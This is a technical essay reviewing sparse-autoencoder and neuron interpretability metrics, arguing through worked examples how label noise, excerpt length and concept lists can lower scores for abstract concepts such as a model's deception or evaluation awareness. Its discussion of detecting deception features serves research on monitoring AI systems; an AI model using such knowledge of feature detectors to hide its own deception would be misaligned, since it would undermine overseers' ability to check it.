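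In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different labelled datasets led to very different explanations. They also found that the concepts in those datasets were often harder to learn than the classes they were used to explain, and they argue that researchers should use only concepts that are easy to learn. This advice is sensible, since a concept explains little if nobody can detect it reliably. But if abstract concepts are harder to learn, which seems likely, researchers who follow the advice will drop them from the list before computing any scores.

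### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, combine match and exclusiveness in one number, the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). For each concept, they train a decision tree, which classifies inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests on feature strengths. The first test uses the single feature that best separates the labelled inputs, and its accuracy is $a_1$. They then remove that feature and search again, which gives the runner-up's accuracy, $a_2$. They also grow the original tree deeper and record its accuracy $c_i$ at each depth $i$, up to a depth $n$ where it is nearly perfect.

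$$\mathrm{local} = 2\,(a_1 - a_2) \qquad \mathrm{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_1)$$

$$\mathrm{FMS} = a_1 \times \frac{\mathrm{local} + \mathrm{global}}{2}$$

The local part is 1 if the best feature is perfectly accurate and the runner-up is no better than guessing, which on balanced data means an accuracy of 0.5. The global part is 1 if adding more features does not improve accuracy.

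Breadth lowers a feature's score very little under this formula. For example, an SAE might have the same perfect animal detector as before and also a perfect detector for each of ten equally common species. If half the data are animals, the dog detector, used to detect animals, correctly classifies all the non-animals and a tenth of the animals, so its accuracy is 0.55. The local part for "animal" is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. A concept with two kinds, such as "parent" with mothers and fathers, would score 0.75 in the same situation. The broader concept scores higher, which is the reverse of what happens with MS.

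An easy substitute lowers the score much more. Härle and colleagues found that their second-best toxicity feature was active only on derogatory words but could still detect most of the toxic text. Suppose such a swear-word feature is 85% accurate on the test data. A perfect toxicity feature then has a local part of 0.3 and scores 0.65. On data where more of the insults are polite and more of the swearing is friendly, the swear-word feature might be only 60% accurate, and the same toxicity feature would score 0.90. Deception has the same problem, because many texts in a dataset of lies can easily contain words such as "secretly" and "pretended".

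Härle and colleagues used three datasets in tests with the language model Llama 3 8B. One has toxic and harmless text, one has lines from Shakespeare with modern versions, and one has 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. They compared ordinary SAEs with a guided SAE, which they trained on the labels to represent each concept with one chosen feature.

| SAE | Toxicity | Shakespearean style | Private information (average of 24) |
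|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the dataset without labels | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Pretrained on general text | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Guided by labels | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Toxicity is the least concrete of these concepts, since the same word can be an insult or a joke. It isn't consistently penalized, because it scores lowest in the SAE trained without labels, by only 0.02, but highest in the pretrained SAE. The differences in the first row also mean little, because the scores there barely reflect the accuracy of the best features, which was about 70%. If no feature carried any information about a concept, every accuracy would be 0.5, the local part would be 0 and the global part 1, and the score would be 0.25.

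In the guided SAE, toxicity does score well below the other concepts. Härle and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the concept and suggest splitting it into parts such as hate speech and profanity. But the lower score isn't evidence of bias, because the guided toxicity feature was also a worse detector, with an accuracy of 78% against 89% for style and 91% for private information.

The labels may explain part of the gap in accuracy. Each text in the toxicity dataset has a rating from 0 to 1, and Härle and colleagues turned it into a yes or a no at 0.5. The ratings come from an automated tool, Perspective API, whose documentation treats 0.7 as meaning that seven people in ten would find the text toxic. On that reading, nearly half of all readers would disagree with the label of a text close to the threshold. There is no comparable dispute about whether something is a phone number.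 (Concrete concepts can do badly too. The ordinary SAE needed more than 750 features to detect phone numbers, user names or IP addresses as accurately as one guided feature.)

### Jensen-Shannon separability

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, don't search for a best feature. They take every unit in a layer and measure how differently it behaves across the classes of a dataset. For $k$ classes, let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activation strengths on inputs of class $i$, let $M$ be the average of these distributions, and let $H$ be entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The unit's score is

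$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The numerator is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. $D$ is 0 if the unit's activation strengths have the same distribution on every class and 1 if its activation strengths on different classes never overlap. A layer's score is the average of $D$ over its units.

The five datasets cover parts of speech, kinds of names, news topics, emotions, and the subjects of encyclopedia entries. Fereidouni and colleagues tested four SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and one for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the highest-scoring Gemma SAE.

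| Units | Parts of speech | Names | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons | 0.343 | 0.308 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 |
| Gemma SAE | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek neurons | 0.367 | 0.325 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 |
| DeepSeek SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 |

Emotions, the least tangible of these classes, rank last in all four Gemma SAEs. In the DeepSeek SAE, parts of speech rank last and emotions rank fourth of five, so the Gemma ranking doesn't establish a penalty on emotions. The formula and the labels are the same for both models, so the change in order must come from the features. The emotion labels are also rough, because the dataset's creators derived them from the hashtags on tweets. The scores are averages over whole datasets, so there is no separate figure for anger or surprise.

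A more serious difficulty is that the average includes units that have nothing to do with the classes. A perfect deception feature might be active equally often and equally strongly on accounting fraud, doping, propaganda and fake product demos. Its distributions would then be identical across the news dataset's classes of business, sport, world news and technology, and its score would be 0. It would count as a thoroughly polysemantic unit because its one concept isn't on the list. Fereidouni and colleagues set $D$ to 1 for any unit whose activations all come from one class, so a feature that is active only on the word "Nasdaq", and only in business stories, would get the top score.

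Some of the apparent polysemanticity may come from forcing every text into one class. The story "Microsoft, Dell big winners of Air Force deal" is about both business and technology, but its only label is "business". The units that Fereidouni and colleagues examined had strengths typical of business, shifted somewhat towards technology. They interpret this as a sign of polysemantic encoding, but a unit that tracked how much a text is about business would behave the same way.

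Fereidouni and colleagues tried to delete single concepts from the models without harming others. Methods that weaken a unit selectively were more precise where the separability score was higher (a correlation of 0.77). That result compares whole layers on whole datasets and covers both ordinary neurons and SAE features, so it gives no reason to distrust an individual low-scoring feature.

### How wrong labels lower a perfect feature's score

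Suppose a deception feature is active on every deceptive text and on nothing else, but 10% of the labels are wrong, at random. The feature's measured accuracy is then 0.90. FMS falls further because the wrong labels lower both the accuracy and the local part of the score. If the next-best feature has chance accuracy, 0.50, the local part is 0.80. With a global part of 1, the two parts average 0.90, and the score is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. In general, a share $e$ of wrong labels limits a perfect feature to an FMS of $(1-e)^2$.

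The table below gives the same calculation for other scores. F1 combines the share of activating texts that carry the label with the share of labelled texts that activate the feature, and it is 1 only if both are 1.

| Score of a perfect feature | 10% wrong labels | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced classes | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| FMS | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Jensen-Shannon separability, two classes | 0.73 | 0.53 |
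| F1, concept in a tenth of texts | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| F1, concept in a hundredth of texts | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Labelling errors do much more damage when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 texts are deceptive. Flipping a tenth of the labels leaves 90 deceptive texts correctly labelled and mislabels 90 honest ones as deceptive, so the feature is active on only half of the 180 texts labelled "deceptive". The last row is too pessimistic for most real datasets, because labellers seldom mislabel clearly honest texts, such as recipes, and make most of their errors on borderline ones.

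This is bias in the strict sense, and it can reverse a ranking. A feature with a 5% error rate, for a concrete concept with clean labels, gets an FMS of 0.90 and outranks the perfect deception feature at 0.81. The bias comes from disputed labels, and abstraction matters only because people disagree more about abstract cases. The score would not be biased against an abstract concept with clean labels, such as "sister" in a set of family records.

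Systematic labelling errors do more harm than random ones. Suppose a tenth of the texts are lies without any telltale word, and the labellers mark them all as honest. A token-level feature for telltale words then matches the labels perfectly, while the true deception feature agrees with them on only 90% of texts. The search for the best feature therefore wrongly selects the telltale-word feature and gives it a perfect score.

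### What is on the lists

Most research on SAEs for language models doesn't compile its own list of labelled concepts. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which has become the standard benchmark, combines eight evaluations, six of which need labelled concepts. The judgements in the two right-hand columns below use "relational" and "context-dependent" as defined earlier.

| Task | Labelled concepts | Relational | Context-dependent |
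|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, biographies | profession | partly | little |
| Sparse probing, Amazon reviews | product category | no | little |
| Sparse probing, Amazon reviews | positive or negative sentiment | partly | yes |
| Sparse probing, parliamentary proceedings | language | no | no |
| Sparse probing, GitHub | programming language | no | no |
| Sparse probing, news | topic | no | little |
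| RAVEL, cities | country, continent, language | yes | no |
| RAVEL, Nobel laureates | country of birth, field, gender | partly | no |
| Feature absorption | first letter of a word | no | no |
| Unlearning | hazardous biology | no | little |
| Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation | such as profession and gender | partly | little |

The relational concepts on the list are only weakly relational. For example, the name "Paris" is enough to identify the country as France. Sentiment is the only concept that clearly depends on context, as in "not bad at all". None of the concepts depends on what a speaker believes or what an agent is trying to achieve. Convenience probably explains much of this, since star ratings and file names already provide labels, whereas few archives record which statements their authors believed.

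Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled concepts are a small subset of what a language model encodes. Their sparse probing evaluation has 35 yes-or-no tasks. With one feature per task, it can pick out at most 35 features, or about 0.05% of an SAE with 65,000. The tasks test for concepts such as professions and programming languages, so an SAE with an excellent deception feature does no better on them than one without it. Choosing an SAE design by these results favours designs that capture the tested concepts.

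A concept's absence from the list is no evidence about whether a feature is monosemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* similarly distinguishes criteria for monosemanticity from criteria for being intelligible to people. On its account, a monosemantic unit must map onto a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. A unit can meet both conditions without matching any label on a list.

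A feature gets a low score if the list has only a near match for it. If dogs are a tenth of the animals, an animal detector tested against the label "dog" has an IoU of 0.1, and so does a dog detector tested against "animal". A mismatch in breadth therefore lowers the score equally whether the feature is broader or narrower than the label, and abstract features score lower only because most labels on the lists are concrete.

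Sparse probing can also overlook a good feature if the concept appears in only a few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cut each text to 128 tokens, average every feature's strength over the text, and pick the feature whose average differs most between texts with and without the concept. Suppose a deception feature has strength 10 on the two tokens where the lie occurs and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 0.16 in deceptive texts and 0 in honest ones. Suppose also that a feature for sales talk has strength 1 on half the tokens of 60% of the deceptive texts and 20% of the honest ones. Its averages differ by 0.20, so it is picked instead. The classifier is then 70% accurate, although the deception feature would have made it 100% accurate. Language and topic don't have this problem because they run through a whole text. Deception often occurs at one point, and the evidence for it may lie well outside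 a window of 128 tokens.

The benchmark is noisy even for the concepts it covers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran its evaluations on the same SAE with different random seeds. For sparse probing with one feature, two SAEs' scores had to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference was reliable. A later version with 113 datasets instead of five, and a better way of fitting the classifier, reduced this threshold to 0.004. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal did worse. When 500 features were switched off at a time, both scores fell as the SAE trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

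### Metrics that favour broad or narrow labels

Some formulas for scoring how well a label matches a feature can't tell a correct label from one that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures with the label that activate the neuron | IoU |
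|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People use the first measure when they check whether a description fits a unit's top examples. It gives a perfect score to "animal", even though that label is too broad. The second measure gives a perfect score to "dog", which is too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above both.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests of 18 metrics. In the missing labels test, they deleted half of a correct concept's labels at random, as if the concept were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of labelled inputs by adding labels at random, as if the concept were too broad. A reliable metric's score should drop in both tests, and they required a drop for more than 90% of units. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept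 perfectly.

Five metrics passed both tests: IoU, F1, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC, a common measure of how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones, failed the test with extra labels, so it favours concepts that are too broad. The difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept failed the test with missing labels, so it favours concepts that are too narrow. Accuracy failed both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one input in a thousand, deleting half its labels lowers a perfect unit's accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995.

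These results count against the claim that monosemanticity measures in general disadvantage abstract concepts. A feature can easily score well on a broad label under AUC or a check of top examples only. A feature for accusations could pass as a feature for "conflict" or "wrongdoing", and a high score under the label "deception" may deserve as much suspicion as a low one. The way inputs are sampled can also make a broad label too easy to match. Ordinary correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample, but it failed on extra labels when half the inputs came from the unit's strongest activations, a common practice in earlier work on language models.

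FMS also uses accuracy, but on balanced data, where accuracy can distinguish these cases. The earlier detector, with its 95% hit rate and 2% false-alarm rate, is 96.5% accurate on balanced data, however rare the concept is. Balancing therefore protects rare concepts such as deception from an unfairly low score, but it also hides how many of the detector's activations are false alarms in ordinary text.

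### Adding abstract concepts to the list

The method allows researchers to add deception to the list, and the lists have already expanded towards abstract concepts. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built a test from words with several senses, where the right answer depends on the surrounding text. They found that features from deeper layers distinguished the senses better. Toxicity and emotion have also been added. The omission of abstract concepts is therefore a limitation of current benchmarks rather than of the method, and more labelling could correct it.

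Safety-relevant concepts would be harder to label than word senses, where a dictionary limits the choices and the sentence usually shows which one applies. A label for deception has to record what the speaker believed, which often isn't in the text. These labels could come from settings where the belief is known, such as a card game with a record of each player's hand, or a story whose author decides what each character knows. A label for intent would need a record of what the agent was aiming for, and a label for evaluation awareness would need evidence of what the model took its situation to be. Knowing that a task was a test isn't enough, because the model may not have noticed.

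Each deceptive text would also need an honest counterpart on the same topic, in much the same words. Otherwise a token-level feature will match the labels almost as well as a feature for deception, as happened with toxicity and swearing. The deceptive texts should include many kinds of deceit, or a feature for financial fraud will be mistaken for a feature for deception. SAEBench uses 5,000 examples per concept, at least a fifth of them positive, so meeting its standard would take about 1,000 deceptive texts for one concept. These texts would have to be longer than 128 tokens.

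Disagreement among labellers is less of a problem if it is measured, because it can be used to estimate the highest accuracy a feature could score. If two people label the same texts and each makes random, independent errors 10% of the time, they will agree on 82% of the texts (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). We can therefore work backwards from 82% agreement to a 10% error rate, which puts a ceiling of 0.90 on measured accuracy. A feature that scores 0.88 is then close to perfect, though it would look mediocre without the ceiling. The correction fails if the labellers share a misconception, because they will agree often and the estimated ceiling will be too high.

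Labels can't help with concepts that the model represents poorly. On their labelled tasks, Karvonen and colleagues got quite different patterns from Pythia-160M than from Gemma 2 2B, which has more than ten times as many parameters. They suggest that the smaller model represents spelling, professions and demographics more weakly. If a small model represents professions poorly, a low score for deception in a model of modest size may be due more to the model than to the SAE or the scoring method.

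## Scores that test a written explanation of a feature

A language model writes a description of each feature, and the description can name any concept, including deception, so explanation scores don't need a list of labelled concepts. A low score may reflect a poor feature, but it may also reflect a poor description, a misreading of the description, or excerpts that left out something important.

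### From activating texts to a score

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), and estimated that explaining a million features costs about $200. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Collect activating texts. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model, 256 tokens at a time, and recorded where each feature was active.
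2. Write an explanation. A second language model, the explainer, read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. It then wrote a short description of what they had in common.
3. Test the explanation. A language model acting as judge received the description and a fresh set of excerpts, some of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did.

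The main tests differ in what the judge has to predict.

- In simulation, the judge predicts the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, the judge reads whole excerpts and picks out the ones that activate the feature. It does not have to say which token is responsible.
- In fuzzing, every excerpt has some tokens marked. In some excerpts the marks are on tokens that activate the feature, and in others they are on tokens that do not. The judge picks out the excerpts with correct marks.

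Simulation is the oldest test and takes the most compute. Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting only whether a feature is active captures most of what matters, because an SAE feature is off nearly all the time. Researchers can report detection and fuzzing results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active excerpts that the judge accepts and the share of inactive excerpts that it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

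### When the excerpt leaves out the deciding fact

In an invented example, a feature has the explanation "a speaker states something they know to be false", and it is active in exactly those cases. The judge reads eight short excerpts, four where the feature is active and four where it is inactive.

One active excerpt includes both the lie and the fact that exposes it: "I posted the cheque on Monday," he said, and slid it back into the drawer. In the other three, that fact came several pages earlier, so the excerpt looks like an ordinary remark about a meeting, a repair or a birthday. The judge accepts the first excerpt, rejects the other three, and correctly rejects all four honest ones.

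$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{4}{4}\right) = 0.625$$

Given the whole documents, the judge would have accepted all four lies and the score would have been 1.0. Short excerpts would not lower the score of a perfect dog detector, because they contain the word "dog" or "terrier". The two detectors are equally accurate but get different scores, so this is bias in the sense defined earlier. It affects concepts that depend on context, but not concepts that are only general, such as "animal", because an excerpt about a whale is enough to show that an animal is present.

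Asking the judge for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers wouldn't help, because the AUC is also 0.625 if the judge can't distinguish the three hidden lies from the four honest remarks.

The explainer has the same problem, since it works from excerpts of the same length. It might describe the feature as responding to reassuring remarks. Suppose all four lies and one of the honest statements are reassuring. This wrong explanation then scores ½ × (1 + ¾) = 0.875, higher than the right one. A researcher who keeps the best-scoring explanation would mislabel a perfect deception feature.

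Paulo and colleagues expected their procedure to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text, and left those for future work. Longer excerpts would have required fewer examples or a more capable and expensive explainer. So this bias comes from the excerpt length, which researchers can change, while the penalty on general concepts in MS comes from its formula.

Some features are never tested because they don't activate in the sampled text. Paulo and colleagues found that in an SAE with 131,000 features for the language model Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 256-token stretches. That fell to 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. The kind of text mattered at least as much as its length, since only 1% were never active in 256-token stretches of text closer to the SAE's training data.

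Missing context can also make a unit for a concrete concept look polysemantic. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of the cases that seemed unrelated, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which his tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

### Words, topics and the choice of inactive excerpts

Paulo and colleagues point out that an explanation can do well on fuzzing if it names the right tokens but ignores the context. It tends to do worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "the" in legal contracts. In the detection test, the inactive excerpts are random text that contains "the" but no contracts. In the fuzzing test, the wrong marks are on other words in the same contracts.

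| Explanation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| The word "the" | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Legal contracts | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The word "the" in legal contracts | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Detection therefore favours explanations that name a topic, while fuzzing favours those that name a word. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both, because a gap between the two scores may mean the judge is reaching its answers for the wrong reason.

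Even a high score on both tests doesn't show that a feature tracks an abstract concept. Suppose a feature detects insurance fraud, and the explanation says "statements in insurance claims". Inactive excerpts drawn from random text are rarely about insurance, so the judge will reject nearly all of them and accept nearly all the active ones. If the feature is active on each entire false statement, the explanation may also score well on fuzzing. The mistake would show up only if the inactive excerpts included honest insurance claims. Without them, an abstract feature gets a high score under a concrete label that doesn't fit, which is the opposite error from an unfairly low score.

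The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report for their neuron descriptions also comes from a comparison with random text, but they ran harder tests too. Using the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching a neuron off. They also used the descriptions to write new passages, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. If a neuron responded to something narrower than its usual topic, a description that named only the topic would be less likely to produce such passages.

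Paulo and colleagues propose two further tests, which have opposite implications for abstract concepts. One compares an embedding of the description with embeddings of the excerpts. It has the same problem as similarity scores, because for a deception feature to score well, a forged invoice would have to be closer to the word "deception" than an honest invoice is.

Intervention scoring, the other test, ignores the activating texts. Researchers turn the feature up, let the model write, and measure how much more likely the explanation seems to a judge who has read the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. If a feature like this has a clear effect, a low detection score mainly shows that its inputs are hard to describe.

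### Features from untrained networks

A useful score should be able to tell features that a network learned from features of a network that learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

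- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, except that it kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token before the first layer);
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a stable identity.

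Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features from the randomised versions scored much like those from the trained one, while the control scored near chance. Detection scores were similar. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, where the scores distinguished the trained model from a random one. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change the pattern in the models they rechecked.

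Some of the sampled features suggest how this can happen. In one untrained model, a feature was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Even a random network gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can learn to recognise that token. The feature cleanly detects the word but mixes three of its meanings. Its written explanation wrongly mentioned units of measurement and abbreviations, so the example should not be taken as a typical high scorer.

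Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found regions that seemed to predict emotion. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a stated alternative, such as a random network.

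That comparison could help abstract features. A random network can have a feature for "trainers", but it can't have learned which statements are lies. If researchers gave credit only for what a trained model has beyond a random one, word detectors would lose most of their advantage. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing networks in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They also mention the knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, as a chess concept that need not be sparse in the way words are. A fork is also a relation between pieces, so recognising a single piece isn't enough to detect one.

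Heap and colleagues conclude that the standard metrics miss an important aspect of features, which they call "abstractness". A metric can miss abstractness without being biased against it, as when a good word detector and a good deception detector both score 0.8. However, the equal averages for trained and random models don't rule out bias. Suppose 70 of a trained model's features detect words and score 0.85, and 30 detect abstract concepts and score 0.75. The average is 0.82, the same as for a random model whose features all detect words and score 0.82. The gap between word detectors and abstract ones is visible only in the scores of individual features.

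### Token distribution entropy

To look for the missing aspect, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. They took the examples that activated a feature most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

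In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy therefore showed a difference between the trained and randomised models that the average explanation score did not.

Heap and colleagues say that entropy does not measure abstractness directly, and it can be misleadingly high or low. A feature equally active on "lie", "lies", "lied" and "lying" has an entropy of 2 but is still a token-level feature. A feature that detected every lie, but was active only on the full stop at the end, would have an entropy of 0. The control had high entropy throughout because its features were active across unrelated tokens.

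In an appendix, they plot entropy against fuzzing score for individual features of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Version of the model | Entropy and explanation score |
|---|---|
| Control | High entropy, low scores, no correlation |
| Randomised | The higher the entropy, the lower the score tends to be |
| Trained | The same tendency, but weaker, with some features high on both |

Some trained features are active on many different tokens, yet a judge can still predict which ones from a written description. These features are the best evidence here against a simple bias. They might well have scored low on a similarity measure because their examples vary, but a description can capture what the examples share.

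The weaker tendency that remains in the trained model is harder to interpret. It could be a bias against features that don't depend on particular words. It could also be a fair result if features spread over many tokens are more often mixtures, as they presumably are in the random networks, which haven't learned to group words by meaning. Deciding between these would require an independent measure of how accurate each feature is, and the plot contains only entropy and score. High entropy also doesn't imply a relational or context-dependent concept, since "body parts" is a concrete concept spread over many words.

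### Low scores for word pieces and function words

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, found that some features for particular strings of letters get low explanation scores. Such features should score best if the scores simply favoured the concrete. The paper's autoencoder differs from an SAE in that each feature is either 0 or 1, and training discourages features from being active too often or together.

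The ComSem method scores a feature by first collecting tokens on which the feature is among the ten most active, together with the sentences they come from. A language model uses five of these examples to describe what the tokens have in common. It then classifies further active tokens, usually no more than eight, by whether they fit the description. The score is the share classified as fitting.

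| Explanation the model gave | What activated the feature | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Body part nouns | Words such as "head" and "chin" | 1.0 |
| Modal auxiliary verbs expressing ability or possibility | Forms such as "could" and "can" | 1.0 |
| Verbs of visual attention or perception | Words such as "gazing" and "stared" | 0.875 |
| Abbreviations or truncated forms of words | Word pieces | 0.0 |
| Tokens related to trembling or shaking actions | Word pieces ending in "em" | 0.0 |
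| Common auxiliary verbs and determiners | Function words in similar contexts | 0.0 |

The feature for "ability or possibility" has a perfect score, though that concept is much more abstract than the letters "em". The "em" feature failed partly because of its examples. Four of the five that Cho and colleagues print contain "trembled", and the fifth is "lem me guess". The model wrote an explanation about trembling, which did not fit the remaining tokens.

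The instructions also contributed to such failures. They forbid non-semantic answers such as "BPE Subword Token", a technical name for a word piece, so a model that correctly recognised a collection of word pieces was not allowed to say so. This is also a bias, but against features that have no meaning a person would name.

The function words are less clear evidence. Cho and colleagues suggest that words with little meaning may carry information about the surrounding text. If so, one of these features might track a property of the whole sentence, possibly an abstract one, while the judge looks for a shared meaning in "was" and "only". The feature would then score zero because it depends on context but was judged by its tokens. Cho and colleagues list this reliance on tokens as a limitation of their method and of the older ones.

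ComSem also never tests an explanation on inactive tokens. An explanation that is too broad can get full marks if it covers every active token, just as "animal" can pass as the explanation of a neuron that responds to pets when people check only the top examples. The instructions are meant to prevent this by ruling out answers such as "words". So the high scores show that the descriptions fit the active tokens, but not that the features are active only where the descriptions apply.

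### Which activations the explanation has to cover

The choice of excerpts shown to the explainer matters most for general concepts. Suppose a feature detects animals of ten equally common species but activates most strongly on dogs. If the explainer sees only the top excerpts, it will write "dogs". This explanation gets a perfect score when tested on other top excerpts, so the animal feature scores highly as a dog feature. The explanation is too narrow for a random sample of active excerpts. It covers only one in ten of them, which gives a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.1 + 1) = 0.55.

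Paulo and colleagues report that explanations written from the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly were often concise and specific but missed much of the feature's activity. Random sampling from all the active excerpts gave broader explanations, which sometimes described the strongest cases less well. Sampling evenly across activation strengths could make explanations so broad that they conveyed little.

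Weak activations also change what seems to count as one concept. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that activates more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. The Titanic neuron activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. These could be parts of a broader concept or faint associations with a narrow one, and the examples alone don't show which.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) keeps the usual explanations based on high activations but changes the test. The judge reads three examples, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range, and ranks them using only the explanation. The score is the share of questions in which the judge gets the whole order right, and guessing would give about 17%.

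Ranking catches errors that yes-or-no tests miss. Zhang and Wang made 80 synthetic features and gave each a correct explanation and an incorrect one that swapped the middle and high activations. Ranking scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A test that predicted strengths in fixed bands did so for 67, and yes-or-no and fuzzing-style tests did so for at most 22. A yes-or-no test would have the same trouble distinguishing "mostly dogs, sometimes other animals" from "mostly other animals, sometimes dogs".

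But ranking penalizes features for concepts that don't come in degrees. Suppose a deception feature is off for the honest example and almost equally strong on two lies. The judge can identify the honest example but has to guess the order of the lies, so it gets the full order right only half the time, and the feature scores 50% despite being an excellent detector. A feature for phone numbers would have the same problem, so the penalty applies to all-or-nothing features, whether concrete or abstract.

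Zhang and Wang applied the test to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. They compared features by dominance, the average share of an SAE's total activation that comes from one feature. The most dominant quarter averaged 61.8% on the test, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The gap is small, and dominance is not the same as abstraction, since a feature for commas could be dominant. The gap also seems to partly reflect a real difference between the features. In synthetic SAEs with known concepts, where no language model acted as judge, dominant features were again less likely to respond to only one concept.

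A wider range of activation strengths doesn't make up for a narrow range of texts. testingthewaters (2026) makes this point about the recent neuron studies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, and notes that one aim of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had tested. Ordinary web text probably contains more discussion of lying than recognisable lies. A deception feature explained from that text could be described as "words about dishonesty", and the explanation's score would be weak evidence of how the feature behaves when a model deceives someone.

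### Rubrics and the count of neurons with one job

Some evaluations replace prediction with a rubric, a set of instructions for judging a feature's examples directly. Rubrics that sort features into low-level and high-level have been used to evaluate RouteSAE and the newer *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two designs that draw on several layers of a model. RouteSAE learns which layer to use for each token, while ScopeSAE picks the layer that matters most for the model's prediction.

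Sorting is useful because it allows a separate average for each group. Otherwise, an SAE could raise its overall score just by having more features for single words. But the judge's sorting depends on what the excerpts include. If they show the short remarks from the deception example without the facts that make them lies, the judge may class the feature as low-level or find no pattern.

The two most optimistic studies of late 2026 judged neurons rather than SAE features. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% do something nobody yet understands. He warns that these numbers depend on how far one looks into weak activations. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% or less for unrelated concepts is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons.

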